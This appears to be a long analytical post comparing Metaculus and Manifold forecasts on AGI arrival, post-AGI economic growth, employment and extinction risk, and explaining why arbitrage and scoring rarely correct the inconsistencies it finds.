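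Forecasters therefore expected growth to more than double and about a third of American jobs to disappear. These forecasts are compatible, although one might expect faster growth with such heavy job losses. If the US economy also grew by 7.41% a year for five years, it would become 43% larger with a third fewer workers, so output per worker would more than double.

Both forecasts come from a few dozen people and have moved a lot. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had a median of 9.45% and an upper quartile of 23.3%, twice the later one. The employment forecast started higher, at 47.6% with 16 forecasters, in an early copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population ratio?* (2024)

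Two questions in the series can be strictly checked against each other. World GDP per head can't be higher when the population includes digital humans (minds running on computers) than when it includes only biological ones, because the same output is divided among more people. In September 2024, Metaculus showed $24,500 for biological humans only. Another copy from that year, of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita (biological plus digital humans)?* (2024), showed $31,400, which should have been the lower figure. By July 2026 the medians were in the right order, at $25,700 for biological humans only and $23,800 for both, and so were the quartiles. Each question had fewer than 20 forecasters, so two or three people could have caused the reversal or removed it.

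### Growth forecasts that don't assume AGI

Metaculus also asks about growth without mentioning AGI. Most of the copies behind the next table are undated.

| Question | Median (quartiles) or probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| World growth in 2030 | 4.39% (2.86–6.01) | 36 |
| Highest world growth in any year this century | 11.3% (7.21–28.9) | 52 |
| First year with output 30% above every earlier year | Jan 2055 (Dec 2035–2123) | 114 |
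| Ten-year average world growth first exceeds 10% | 2072 (2042–after 2170) | 51 |
| World output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 43% | 92 |
| US growth sets a new annual record before 2030 | 12% | 156 |

The 30% threshold matches what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls explosive growth. The forecast for the first year of such growth, which appears beside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), has a median of January 2055. This implies at least a 50% chance of explosive growth this century. But the forecast for the century's highest growth, from Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth*, has an upper quartile of 28.9%, which implies at most a 25% chance of reaching 30%.

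The two forecasts contradict each other. A year that beats every earlier year by 30% also beats the previous year by at least 30%, so the wording doesn't obviously explain the contradiction. Metaculus pools both forecasts in the same way. The age of the copies is also an unlikely explanation, because a September 2024 copy of Matthew_Barnett's page had a similar median for the first 30% year, March 2051. The most likely cause is that different people answered the two questions.

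The highest-growth forecast is also slightly too low to fit WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020). Doubling in four years takes average growth of 18.9% a year, so at least one year must have growth that fast. Forecasters gave the doubling a 43% chance before 2050, but a straight line between the quartiles of the highest-growth forecast gives only about a 39% chance of any such year this century. The highest-growth forecast does fit Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 10%?* (2020), so the inconsistency is limited to very fast growth.

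Forecasters also disagree about explosive growth by a fixed date. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, they give the economist an 85% chance of winning his bet against explosive growth, which leaves 15% for a year of 30% growth before 2043. The Metaculus date forecast implies about 34% for the same event, and Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* was at 45%. Different pooling rules for yes/no and date questions could explain part of the gap between the two Metaculus figures.

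### From AGI dates to growth

If AGI arrives at least five years before some date t, and high growth follows within five years, then high growth arrives by t. So

P(high growth by t) ≥ P(AGI by t − 5 years) × P(high growth within five years of AGI, if AGI arrives by t − 5 years).

The product is only a minimum because high growth can also happen without AGI. The formula also works for other periods. The question about human-level AI covers the 15 years after its development, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth in that period.

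The next table applies the formula, again with straight lines between quartiles. The first two rows use the general AI forecast from October 2025, and the others use the one from July 2026. For the 7.41% row, it makes no difference whether "average annual growth" covers all five years or only the fifth, because an average of 7.41% requires at least one year of 7.41% or more.

| High growth | AGI early enough | Growth given AGI | Minimum chance | Forecast chance |
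|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output up 30% in a year, by January 2055 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 50% |
| World output up 30% in a year, by the end of 2099 | at least 75% | 58% | 44% | at most 25% |
| World growth of 7.41% in a year, by the end of 2099 | at least 75% | 50% | 38% | about 74% |
| US output per head up 15% in a year, by the end of 2033 | 32% | under 25% | under 8% | 20% |

Three of the four forecasts pass. The one that fails is the highest-growth forecast, which already contradicted the date of the first 30% year.

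The table assumes that the 58% applies equally to early and late AGI, but the forecasts are inconsistent even without that assumption. If AGI has at least a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2084, and explosive growth fails to follow it at most 42% of the time, then the two happen together at least 33% of the time, which is still above 25%. A difference in definitions could resolve the inconsistency. The question about human-level AI opened in January 2020, seven months before the general AI question, so it was probably written with a separate standard in mind. A system could pass the general AI test without being "human-level" in that sense.

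The forecast for the first year with output 25% above every earlier year leads to the same conclusion. Its upper quartile was 13.7 years after AGI, which, added to the October 2025 upper quartile for general AI of June 2045, gives early 2059. By the bounds for sums of dates and gaps, the chance of a 25% growth year by then must be at least 50%. But the forecast for the century's highest annual growth has a median of 11.3%, which implies a less than 50% chance of such a year in the whole century.

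The last row of the table comes from a wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per head would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it would not. These odds correspond to a 20% chance, but the first group presumably thinks the chance is higher and the second thinks it is lower. The calculation also uses a forecast of world growth in place of US growth, so although the row passes comfortably, the result is only approximate.

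Forecasts for the next few years pass trivially because the minimum is zero: high growth before 2030 could follow five years after AGI only if AGI had arrived before 2025. One such forecast is the 12% chance of a new US growth record, which Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high before 2030?* defines as more than 8.7% in a year. Another is the 8% chance that Metaculus (2024) gave in October 2025 to US employment falling below its Covid low of 51.3% of the population in some month of 2030.

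A question about employment in 2035 would be a better test. In October 2025, forecasters gave general AI about a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and about a 67% chance that employment after AGI would be below 51.3%, the Covid low. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that employment falls below that low by the end of 2035. A forecast much lower than 25% would be hard to defend.

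### Why growth can stay slow after AGI

Forecasters gave a 25% chance that growth five years after AGI would be below 3.38%, almost exactly the current rate. A forecaster can take AGI seriously and still have coherent reasons to expect growth that low.

Five years may be too short for AGI to produce explosive growth. Companies can copy software in minutes, but it takes longer to build power stations and factories, reorganise work or win regulators' approval. A trader on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* thought it might happen around 2033 "if everything goes right", but only with an extraordinary increase in solar panel production. The 58% forecast for explosive growth covers 15 years, so a forecaster can accept it and still expect modest growth in the first five.

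The general AI test is also narrow. Building a model car and passing an exam don't show that a system can run a project for months, remember what it learned and cooperate with colleagues. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Metaculus's median date for it was May 2042 in an undated copy of the page by WilliamKiely. That is about nine years later than the median date for general AI recorded in October 2025, so many forecasters apparently do not expect the first general AI to transform the economy by itself.

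GDP can also miss part of the change because it counts goods and services at their market prices. If AI makes legal advice or software almost free, people may use far more of it while measured output barely rises. GDP per head also depends on who counts as a person, so the parties to the growth bet agreed to count only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

Experts expect even less growth than Metaculus forecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected the US economy to grow around 4% a year and labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That seven-point drop is far milder than the 20-point drop in the employment ratio that Metaculus forecasters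 expected within five years of AGI, although the measures differ because participation includes people looking for work.

A median of 7.41% can be compatible with an early burst of growth. Metaculus's median wait for a year of 25% growth was 3.36 years after AGI, and one such year plus four at 3.3% would average 7.6%. But growth that fast would probably last more than one year, and the two medians do conflict if forecasters expect the boom to continue.

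### A series that closes in January 2036

The growth, employment and extinction questions are all scheduled to close and resolve on 1 January 2036. AGI has to arrive by 1 January 2031 for that date to be at least five years after AGI arrives. The chance of that was about 51% in the July 2026 forecast for general AI, up from 36% in the snapshot a month earlier.

The meaning of the 7.41% growth forecast depends on how Metaculus treats the other half of the futures, in which AGI arrives after the deadline. If Metaculus keeps the deadline and cancels the growth question in those futures, the forecast covers only growth after an AGI that arrives by the end of 2030, and multiplying it by the chance of AGI at any later date is wrong. If Metaculus extends the deadline, the forecast covers late arrivals as well. The two readings could have quite different answers, because an early AGI probably goes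 with fast technical progress but leaves companies less time to prepare.

Even if AGI arrives at the end of 2030, Metaculus will probably need to extend the deadline or settle for a provisional figure for 2035 growth. The IMF revised its estimate of 2025 growth in mid-January 2026, so nobody will have a good figure for 2035 on the first day of 2036.

The deadline could distort the forecast for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) in a different way. If AGI arrived in 2033 and people were still alive on 1 January 2036, someone might resolve the question as "no" then, without waiting until 2038. A forecaster who expected this would lower their answer to allow for a late AGI. In October 2025, the question stood at 2%, and general AI had about a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If every forecaster had made that adjustment, the 2% would correspond to an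 extinction risk of about 5% after an AGI that arrives by then.

### Extinction at 1% and existential risk at 40%

In the same month, Metaculus forecasters put existential risk at 40% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, according to the page by casens. This forecast is rightly higher than the one for extinction within five years of AGI, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe, but the size of the difference is puzzling.

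Existential risk is broader than extinction. It usually includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as AI systems permanently taking control while people survive. The question came from a 2022 forum discussion, *Forecasting thread*, which asked how likely existential catastrophe would be for different AGI arrival dates. One participant's answers ranged from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Weighted by the probabilities the participant gave those dates, the answers averaged 50.45%, in line with the participant's original guess of about 50%.

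The time limits differ as well. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) stays open until 2125, while the extinction question covers only the five years after AGI. In October 2025, forecasters who assumed AI would cause human extinction before 2300 put the last death in February 2046, with a lower quartile of May 2033. On that forecast, an extinction caused by AI would have only about a 35% chance of happening by June 2038, five years after the median date for general AI.

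This lowers the 40% to about 14%. Getting from 14% to 2% requires that only one in seven existential catastrophes involve extinction. That is possible, but another forecast makes it less plausible. In October 2025, the page by will_aldred also showed a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. That probability is no higher, even though the question allows decades more for the catastrophe.

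Combining the risk forecasts with that month's general AI dates makes the comparison sharper. AGI had about a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and another 32% in the 2030s, when the risk was 29%. Existential risk overall therefore had to be at least

0.32 × 40% + 0.32 × 29% = 22%.

If those catastrophes mostly happen before 2100, more than 5,000 people would survive about 10 in 11 of them. Someone who expects AI to take power peacefully could believe that, but a typical forecaster probably doesn't.

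Scoring may explain some of the difference. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, but nobody can enjoy a good score after human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is p and submits q. Counting only the score they could live to see, they can expect

(1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q is zero, whatever they believe about p. People who care about their score have a reason to answer close to 0%, and people who want to inform others have to accept a worse expected score. The same incentive affects the question about 5,000 survivors. It is probably weaker for existential risk, because that question closes in 2125 and few of today's forecasters expect to see the result.

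Forecasters also disagree widely, which the published medians don't show. With 70 forecasters, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1.0% but a mean of 13.2%. Since at least half the forecasts were at 1% or below, the rest had to average at least 25%. When a crowd is this divided, a change in who answers can move the median a long way. If 60 people say 1% and 40 say 50%, the median is 1%, but it jumps to 50% if 21 of the 60 skip the question. People who chose to answer a detailed question about existential risk may well have been more worried than those who answered the extinction question.

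A question's wording affects how much people disagree as well as their average forecast. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares forecasts from people worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups' forecasts were closer together when they considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in human wellbeing. A broad question with no near deadline can therefore get a high probability even from people who would give extinction within five years almost no chance. To find out how far this explains the difference between the 1% and the 40%, Metaculus would have to ask the same people about both outcomes, for the same AGI dates and the same number of years afterwards.

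## Do Manifold's AGI markets agree with one another?

Manifold's AGI markets mostly agree when they share a definition but can differ widely otherwise. In the longest series of yearly markets, prices nearly always rise from one year's market to the next, and traders gave superintelligence a lower chance than AGI for every year. But between October 2025 and May 2026, the price of AGI before 2027 ranged from 3% to 19%, depending on the market and on who would decide that AGI had arrived.

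### The yearly ladder

Manifold user RemNi created a yearly ladder, a series of yes/no markets on whether AGI will arrive before each year from 2024 to 2048. AGI here means AI that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The system counts only if someone announces it publicly.

In 2025, each market's page listed the prices of the others, so readers could check the whole ladder at a single moment. The April and June columns below come from three of these lists, on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*

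| AGI before | Feb 2025 | 3 Apr 2025 | 17 Apr 2025 | 7 Jun 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14% | 4% | 5% | 5% | – |
| 2027 | – | 15% | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| 2028 | 47% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 15% |
| 2029 | 57% | 50% | 48% | 48% | 29% |
| 2030 | – | 58% | 60% | 56% | – |
| 2036 | – | 76% | 76% | 77% | – |
| 2048 | – | 90% | 90% | 89% | – |

The last column combines figures from two days. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 29% on 18 April 2026, and the markets for 2027 and 2028 stood at 3% and 15% on 9 May.

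In April 2025, RemNi's AGI ladder gave a later deadline a lower price several times, but only by one percentage point:

- On 3 April, the price fell from 82% before 2041 to 81% before 2042.
- On 9, 10 and 17 April, it fell from 79% before 2038 to 78% before 2039.
- On 13 April, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2032?* stood at 69%, one point above the market for 2033.

Rounding can't make a rising ladder fall, so these contradictions were real, although the unrounded differences may have been tiny. By 7 June, neither the AGI ladder nor RemNi's similar ladder for superintelligence fell at any step.

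The superintelligence markets had a larger contradiction. On 9 April 2025, the list on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?* showed a 23% chance of superintelligence before 2029 and a 16% chance before 2030. A day later, the prices were 15% and 22%. Six days earlier, the 2029 price had been 12%, so a few trades had probably raised it too far before others lowered it. The one-point error for 2038 and 2039 lasted at least eight days.

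The AGI prices fell a long way between February 2025 and spring 2026. On the market for 2027, one trader attributed this to fading excitement after OpenAI announced o3. Another thought people had realised that RemNi, who was to decide the outcome, was gone, leaving the decision to Manifold's moderators, who would be "predictably more conservative". Trading on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* supports the second explanation. In mid-March 2025, after RemNi had deleted their account, traders there were arguing about which definition should replace RemNi's judgement. Meanwhile, one trader spent 4,000 units of play money on NO and moved the price from 10% to 5%. Part of the fall may therefore reflect changed expectations about who would judge AGI rather than when it would arrive.

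### Superintelligence year by year

RemNi's superintelligence markets define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human thinking in virtually every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Such a system should also meet the AGI definition, so superintelligence should never have a higher price than AGI for the same deadline. It didn't in any of the five complete lists from April to June 2025. The table shows the latest list, from Manifold on 7 June.

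| Before | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 6% |
| 2028 | 33% | 10% |
| 2029 | 48% | 19% |
| 2030 | 56% | 23% |
| 2031 | 65% | 31% |
| 2032 | 71% | 40% |
| 2033 | 72% | 44% |
| 2034 | 72% | 49% |
| 2035 | 74% | 51% |

These prices imply a median date of 2029 for AGI and 2034 for superintelligence. A trader on Manifold noticed a similar five-year gap and thought it was far too long, since AGI could automate AI research and lead to superintelligence within a year. Others replied that shortages of data, computing power or energy might slow progress.

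The prices don't actually imply that the typical gap is five years, for the same reason that Metaculus medians need not add up. AGI before 2032 stood at 71%, and superintelligence before 2033 at 44%. If x is the chance that the gap is at most a year, then

71% + x − 100% ≤ 44%,

so x can be as high as 73%. A trader could accept every price in the table and still think that superintelligence would probably follow within a year, as long as the remaining futures combined an early AGI with a very long wait.

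The fast take-off market appears to conflict with the ladder. A fast take-off before 2030 requires superintelligence before 2030, so it can't be more likely than that. Manifold traders gave the take-off a 42% chance in March 2025, but on 3 April they gave superintelligence before 2030 an 18% chance. The take-off market doesn't define superintelligence, so its traders could have used an easier standard. It also had only 16 traders, so a few optimists could have produced the whole difference.

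### Different definitions

The next table compares markets that use different tests for AGI. For markets with one answer per year, each figure is the sum of the prices for all years before the deadline.

| What has to happen | Date of price | Traders | Before 2027 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do any intellectual task (ladder) | 7 Jun 2025 | – | 14% | 56% |
| Same | 9 May 2026 | 309 | 3% | – |
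| AI scores above 95% on the Hendrycks definition | 30 Oct 2025 | 11 | 19% | 42% |
| Most users in a poll say there was AGI | 19 Apr 2026 | 6 | 15% | 35% |
| Most AI researchers agree that superintelligence exists | 23 Feb 2026 | 146 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| One AI system meets four conditions | 9 May 2026 | 10 | – | 50% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | 9 May 2026 | – | 14% | – |

The Hendrycks score is the most exact of these tests. It averages ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* also requires that the system be available to outside customers and that someone announce its score within six months of release. Traders on this market gave AGI a higher chance before 2027 than traders on the ladder did in June 2025, but a lower chance before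 2030. They were therefore not more optimistic about both dates, although the two sets of prices are nearly five months apart.

The 50% comes from Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* To qualify, a single system has to match experts in at least five fields, learn new tasks with little instruction, and carry out useful projects lasting several days. Leading researchers or laboratories must also widely recognise it as AGI, or it must meet OpenAI's definition. These criteria seem at least as demanding as the ladder's, where AGI before 2029 had stood at 29% three weeks earlier. If the two standards are equally hard, the prices imply a 21% chance that AGI arrives in 2029, but in June 2025 the ladder's prices implied only 8% for that year. One difference in the rules could raise this market's price. If the result is ambiguous at the deadline, the creator will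 cancel the market and refund everyone, so traders can ignore that possibility.

A company can also announce AGI without having built it. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave OpenAI a 14% chance of claiming AGI before 2027, xAI 14% and Google DeepMind 12%. Since AGI itself stood at 3% on the ladder, these prices implied at least an 11% chance that OpenAI would claim AGI and the ladder would still resolve NO. The prices are consistent if traders expect premature announcements. In late 2025, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported similar prices for an OpenAI announcement in 2026, between 11% and 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket.

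Relying on experts to resolve a market creates another difference. In March 2025, "weak AGI" by the end of that year stood at 29% on Manifold, while RemNi's ladder had AGI before 2026 at 4% in early April. The weak AGI market's description cites the Metaculus question with the four-part test, but its creator said they would resolve it by their own judgement and the view of most industry experts. The creator had bet on NO despite expecting weak AGI to exist by then, because they doubted that the experts would recognise it.

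Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, a market on the arrival of superintelligence, also depends on agreement among researchers. In February 2026, its prices for 2023 to 2026 added up to 8.6%, compared with 5% for AGI before 2027 on the ladder a day earlier, so superintelligence looked more likely than AGI. However, 5.6 of the 8.6 percentage points were on years that had already ended. Those answers could still win because the rules allow a later survey of researchers to choose a past year. The market's definition of superintelligence is also fairly mild: AI that surpasses most people in most or all fields. One trader objected that this was really the usual definition of AGI.

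In November 2025, a moderator made Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* the baseline for RemNi's ladder. The baseline market uses a different definition of AGI, "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI that employers would prefer to humans for remote jobs. Its creator was still working out the details in April 2025. If the baseline market rules out AGI for a given year and every earlier one, the corresponding ladder market resolves NO. A YES in the baseline market only prompts the moderators to look more closely. The ladder's probability of AGI by a given year should therefore never exceed the baseline market's total probability for that year and all earlier ones.

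### Polls of users

Two markets use polls to decide what counts as AGI. For one of them, Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, the creator planned to ask users at the start of each year whether there was AGI in the previous one. The market resolves to the first year that gets more than 50% YES. The result depends on what people mean by AGI at the time, so the standard can rise or fall as they get used to better systems.

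On 19 April 2026, the answers up to 2028 added up to 28%, one point below the ladder's 29% for AGI before 2029 a day earlier. The agreement doesn't extend to earlier years, since the poll market gave a 15% chance of AGI before 2027. Each year from 2026 to 2035 was priced between 6% and 10%, but with six traders, this even spread may only reflect how few people had bet.

The other market is on whether six months or fewer will separate Manifold's declarations of AGI and superintelligence. Its creator planned a monthly poll on whether "weak" AGI existed, and a nearly identical one on weak superintelligence from September 2024. Neither poll defines its main term, except that a weak system doesn't have to manipulate the physical world. The count starts in the first month when more people answer YES than NO about AGI. The market resolves NO if seven or more months pass before the same happens for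 superintelligence, and YES otherwise.

When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend suggested that a majority would think so in February 2025. That month, traders on RemNi's ladder gave AGI only a 14% chance of arriving before 2026, so the two groups were clearly judging different things.

The market also resolves YES if superintelligence wins a majority before AGI does, which the rules on Manifold describe as a contradiction. This couldn't happen if the same people answered both polls and nobody accepted superintelligence without AGI, because superintelligence would never have more YES votes than AGI. But different people may vote in each poll. For example, if most of the doubters skipped the second poll, AGI could lose by 45 votes to 55 while superintelligence won by 12 to 10. The market would then resolve in favour of a rapid advance from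 AGI to superintelligence, although most voters in the larger poll thought that neither existed.

### "By", "before" and "after"

Some apparent disagreements come from ambiguous wording. On the Hendrycks market, a trader asked whether AGI on 1 July 2027 would count as AGI "by" 2027, and the creator said no, because "by" meant "before". The market's 42% for 2030 is therefore comparable to the ladder's price for AGI before 2030. Someone who took "by 2030" to include that year would compare it with the price for AGI before 2031, which was nine points higher in June 2025.

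Traders can also confuse the chance of AGI in a given year with the chance of AGI by that year. On the remote-worker market, a trader asked what would happen to the 2026 answer if AGI arrived in 2025. The creator replied that only the exact year counts, added this to the rules, and edited the title so that people wouldn't take the answers as cumulative and bid up "2035+".

The resolution criteria for Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* can conflict. The market resolves YES if someone announces or demonstrates AGI after 31 December 2027, and NO if there is no credible announcement by the end of 2027. An AGI first announced in 2030 would satisfy both conditions. The price was 60%, with four traders, but because of this overlap it can't be converted into a probability of AGI by any date.

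### Missing and costly answers

The prices for individual years also depend on which answers a market offers. The poll-majority market originally skipped some years, so a trader who expected AGI in one of them had to choose "Other" or a neighbouring year. The market's creator said the gaps were unintentional and that Manifold charged "an arm and a leg" for extra answers. The creator later added a couple of years, and by April 2026 the market had an answer for every year from 2024 to 2035, with 14% on "Other".

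One answer in the market about agreement among researchers was that AGI would end humanity before they agreed, and nobody could collect on it if it came true. A trader pointed out that people who expect this outcome have no financial reason to bet on it and would do better to buy "Some year after 2040", which covers most of the futures in which they survive to collect. Another replied that you could still buy the extinction answer early and sell it if its price rose. The 32% on "after 2040" in February 2026 may therefore partly reflect bets by people who think superintelligence will come much sooner and kill everyone.

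The same market has no separate answer for superintelligence that is possible but never built. When a trader asked about this, the creator counted that outcome under the answer that such an AI "is not possible to create", which stood at 4%. Readers who take that wording literally would misjudge what the traders believed.

### Expected years and medians

Manifold's most popular AGI market, with about 1,100 traders, asks when AI will pass a high-quality Turing test. Its stated aim is to find the community's median prediction, but its headline shows the expected year, which is a mean. On 8 April 2025, the headline was 2031. A trader who saw that figure added up the prices for 2025 to 2029, got 62%, and asked how the answer could be later than 2029. Another trader explained that the headline was a weighted sum of the years.

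By March 2026, Manifold showed an expected year of 2036 for AGI. The answers run to 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". Little can be inferred about the median from the mean alone. Half the probability on 2026 and half on 2046 would give a mean of 2036, but so could distributions with a median anywhere between those years.

A copy stored in May 2026 shows 2046, but it lacks comments that are in the March copy, so the figure is probably not a later reading. It would also be a strange forecast, because with no answer later than 2049, a mean of 2046 leaves less than a 20% chance of passing the test before 2030.

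Confusing means with medians may also explain the most pessimistic report about Manifold. In late 2025, The Information wrote that the site's traders considered it a coin flip whether AGI would arise before or after 2036. The article doesn't name the market. On RemNi's ladder, AGI before 2036 had been at 77% in June. Prices fell over the following months, but they would have had to fall 27 points to reach 50%. Two other markets had 2036 as their expected year around that time, so someone may have mistaken a mean for the date with even odds.

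One of the two markets mirrored the Metaculus general AI question and showed an expected year of 2036.04 in December 2025. According to Manifold, the Metaculus median on 24 December was May 2033. A single forecast could produce both figures, although they are almost three years apart, because the first is a mean and the second is a median.

For example, the Metaculus forecast from August 2025 had quartiles of November 2027, July 2032 and December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Even if the rest of the last quarter of the probability fell in December 2041, the 1.4% would raise that quarter's average to about 2051. If the probability is spread evenly within each of the other three quarters, the mean of the whole forecast is about 2036, four years after the median, or about 2035 if dates after 2100, the year the Manifold market closes, count as 2100. The real mean was probably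 later, since some of the last quarter must fall between 2041 and 2199. On this basis, the traders on the mirror were no more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasters.

The mirror's price was also old. It had 23 traders and showed the same 2036.04 in April 2025. Between February and December, the Metaculus median moved more than three years later, from April 2030 to May 2033, while the mirror apparently didn't move. In April 2026 it still had 23 traders and showed 2036.38. Its criteria were outdated too. The December copy still required at least 75% on every MMLU subject, which Metaculus had dropped by February 2026.

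## Why do traders and forecasters leave inconsistencies in place?

Traders leave small inconsistencies between AGI markets in place because they would earn too little from correcting them to justify the wait and the risk. On Metaculus, nobody can trade against an inconsistency, and a forecaster who notices one gains almost nothing by acting on it. Traders with real money at stake do correct prices within a single market, but seldom between two separate ones.

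### A trade that cannot lose

Suppose two markets use the same definition of AGI, and "AGI before 2028" stands at 47% while "AGI before 2029" stands at 43%. A share pays $1 if it turns out right and nothing otherwise. A NO share in the first market costs 53 cents and a YES share in the second costs 43 cents, so a trader can buy the pair for 96 cents.

| When AGI arrives | NO on "before 2028" pays | YES on "before 2029" pays | Total | Profit |
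|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | $0 | $1 | $1 | 4 cents |
| During 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 | $1.04 |
| Later or never | $1 | $0 | $1 | 4 cents |

The trader makes at least 4 cents whatever happens. Their purchases also push the first price down and the second up, and if enough people make the same trade, the prices become consistent again.

The possible $2 payout makes the trade worth more than its certain profit of 4 cents. Prices of 47% and 43% imply a chance of minus 4% that AGI arrives during 2028. A trader who thinks the real chance is 10% expects the pair to pay $1.10 on average, but the extra 10 cents comes from betting that AGI will arrive that year.

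### What the trade costs

If both markets resolve promptly, the trader receives the certain dollar by the start of 2028 rather than the end. If AGI arrives before 2028, the YES share pays once the second market resolves. If it doesn't, the NO share pays at the start of 2028.

Turning 96 cents into $1 is a return of 4.2%. At 4% a year, a savings account would do the same in about twelve and a half months, so with a longer wait than that, the savings account beats the certain part of the trade. More generally, let d be the amount by which the earlier deadline's price exceeds the later one's, T the number of years to the earlier deadline, and r the yearly return available elsewhere. The certain profit is worth the wait only if

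d > 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T.

| Years to the earlier deadline | Smallest worthwhile reversal at 4% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 17.4 points |
| 5 | 17.8 points | 37.9 points |
| 10 | 32.4 points | 61.4 points |
| 20 | 54.4 points | 85.1 points |

If two AGI markets have deadlines more than ten years away, the earlier deadline could be priced 30 points above the later one, and a trader who cared only about the certain profit would still earn more from a savings account paying 4% a year. A platform that paid interest on open positions would make smaller gaps worth trading on. Manifold uses play money, so a trader there would compare the profit with what they could win on other markets, which for a skilled trader may be far more than 4% a year.

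A trader can get out early if other people correct the prices, because the pair sells for $1 as soon as the two prices match. This gives traders a second reason to prefer large reversals, since others are likely to notice them soon. Manifold's reversals in April 2025 fit this pattern. The seven-point reversal for superintelligence disappeared within a day, while a one-point reversal for AGI lasted at least eight days. Holding the one-point trade until its deadline in 2038 would have earned about 0.08% a year.

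Thin markets limit the profit further, because each purchase moves the price. If the two invented prices moved evenly and met at 45% after 100 pairs, the average pair would cost 98 cents and the whole trade would earn $2. Traders may also be unable to buy at the displayed price. If each share costs 2 cents more than displayed, the pair costs $1 and there is no certain profit.

The biggest danger is that two creators resolve their markets differently. For example, a company might claim AGI in late 2027. If the first creator accepts the claim, the second rejects it, and nothing more convincing appears in 2028, the first market resolves YES, the second resolves NO, and the trader loses the full 96 cents. A 4% chance of this cancels the otherwise certain profit. The trader also loses money if the first market resolves YES and the second creator cancels the other market and refunds everyone, because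 the trader then gets back only 43 cents. The risk is small on a yearly ladder with a single judge, but 4% seems low for two creators with their own ideas of AGI.

The next table combines the costs for one pair of shares. The fees and the 1% chance of contradictory resolutions are invented, and the table leaves out the possible $2 payout.

| Cents per pair | Earlier deadline in 6 months | In 12 months |
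|---|---|---|
| Certain profit before costs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Return forgone at 4% a year | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Fees | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Risk of contradictory resolutions | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Left over | 0.6 | −1.3 |

On these assumptions, the trade stops paying once the earlier deadline is more than about eight months away.

The more seriously traders take AGI, the less a small, certain profit in dollars should tempt them, a problem that election markets don't have. Some economists argue that the prospect of AGI should raise interest rates, since it would raise the return on capital and savers would want more for locking up their money. Traders would then give up more by tying up money until a market resolves. Some people also doubt that money and property rights will work the same way after AGI. If they don't, a dollar paid out just after AGI arrives might be worth little to the winner.

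### Scores instead of trades

Metaculus rewards its users with scores, and it scores each question separately, even when the questions belong to one group and share a page.

The scores do contain a faint version of the arbitrage. Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. The worked example in the FAQ fits a simple rule for two forecasters: take the natural logarithm of the probability that each gave to the actual outcome, subtract one from the other and multiply by 100. Suppose a rival submits 47% for AGI before 2028 and 43% for AGI before 2029. Someone who submits 45% on both questions will beat the rival's combined score in every possible future:

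- by about 0.2 points if AGI arrives before 2028;
- by about 8 points if it arrives during 2028;
- by about 0.1 points if it arrives later or never.

By comparison, a forecaster who gives 80% instead of 60% to something that then happens scores 29 points more. An hour of research on almost any single question is therefore likely to earn more points than an hour spent making two forecasts consistent.

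The forecaster receives even those few points only when the questions resolve, which for AGI could take decades. Until then, the forecaster has to keep renewing both forecasts, because Metaculus gives no score for the time after a forecast has lapsed. Tournaments can offer cash prizes, but a question series, such as the one about the world five years after AGI, has a leaderboard without prizes or medals.

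Forecasters who spot an inconsistency are rewarded most quickly for writing about it. Every week, Metaculus picks six top comments, counting only votes cast in the seven days after a comment appears. Upvotes and "change my mind" votes each make up 40% of the ranking. A sharp comment about two conflicting AGI forecasts could be picked within days, even if no reader went on to change a forecast.

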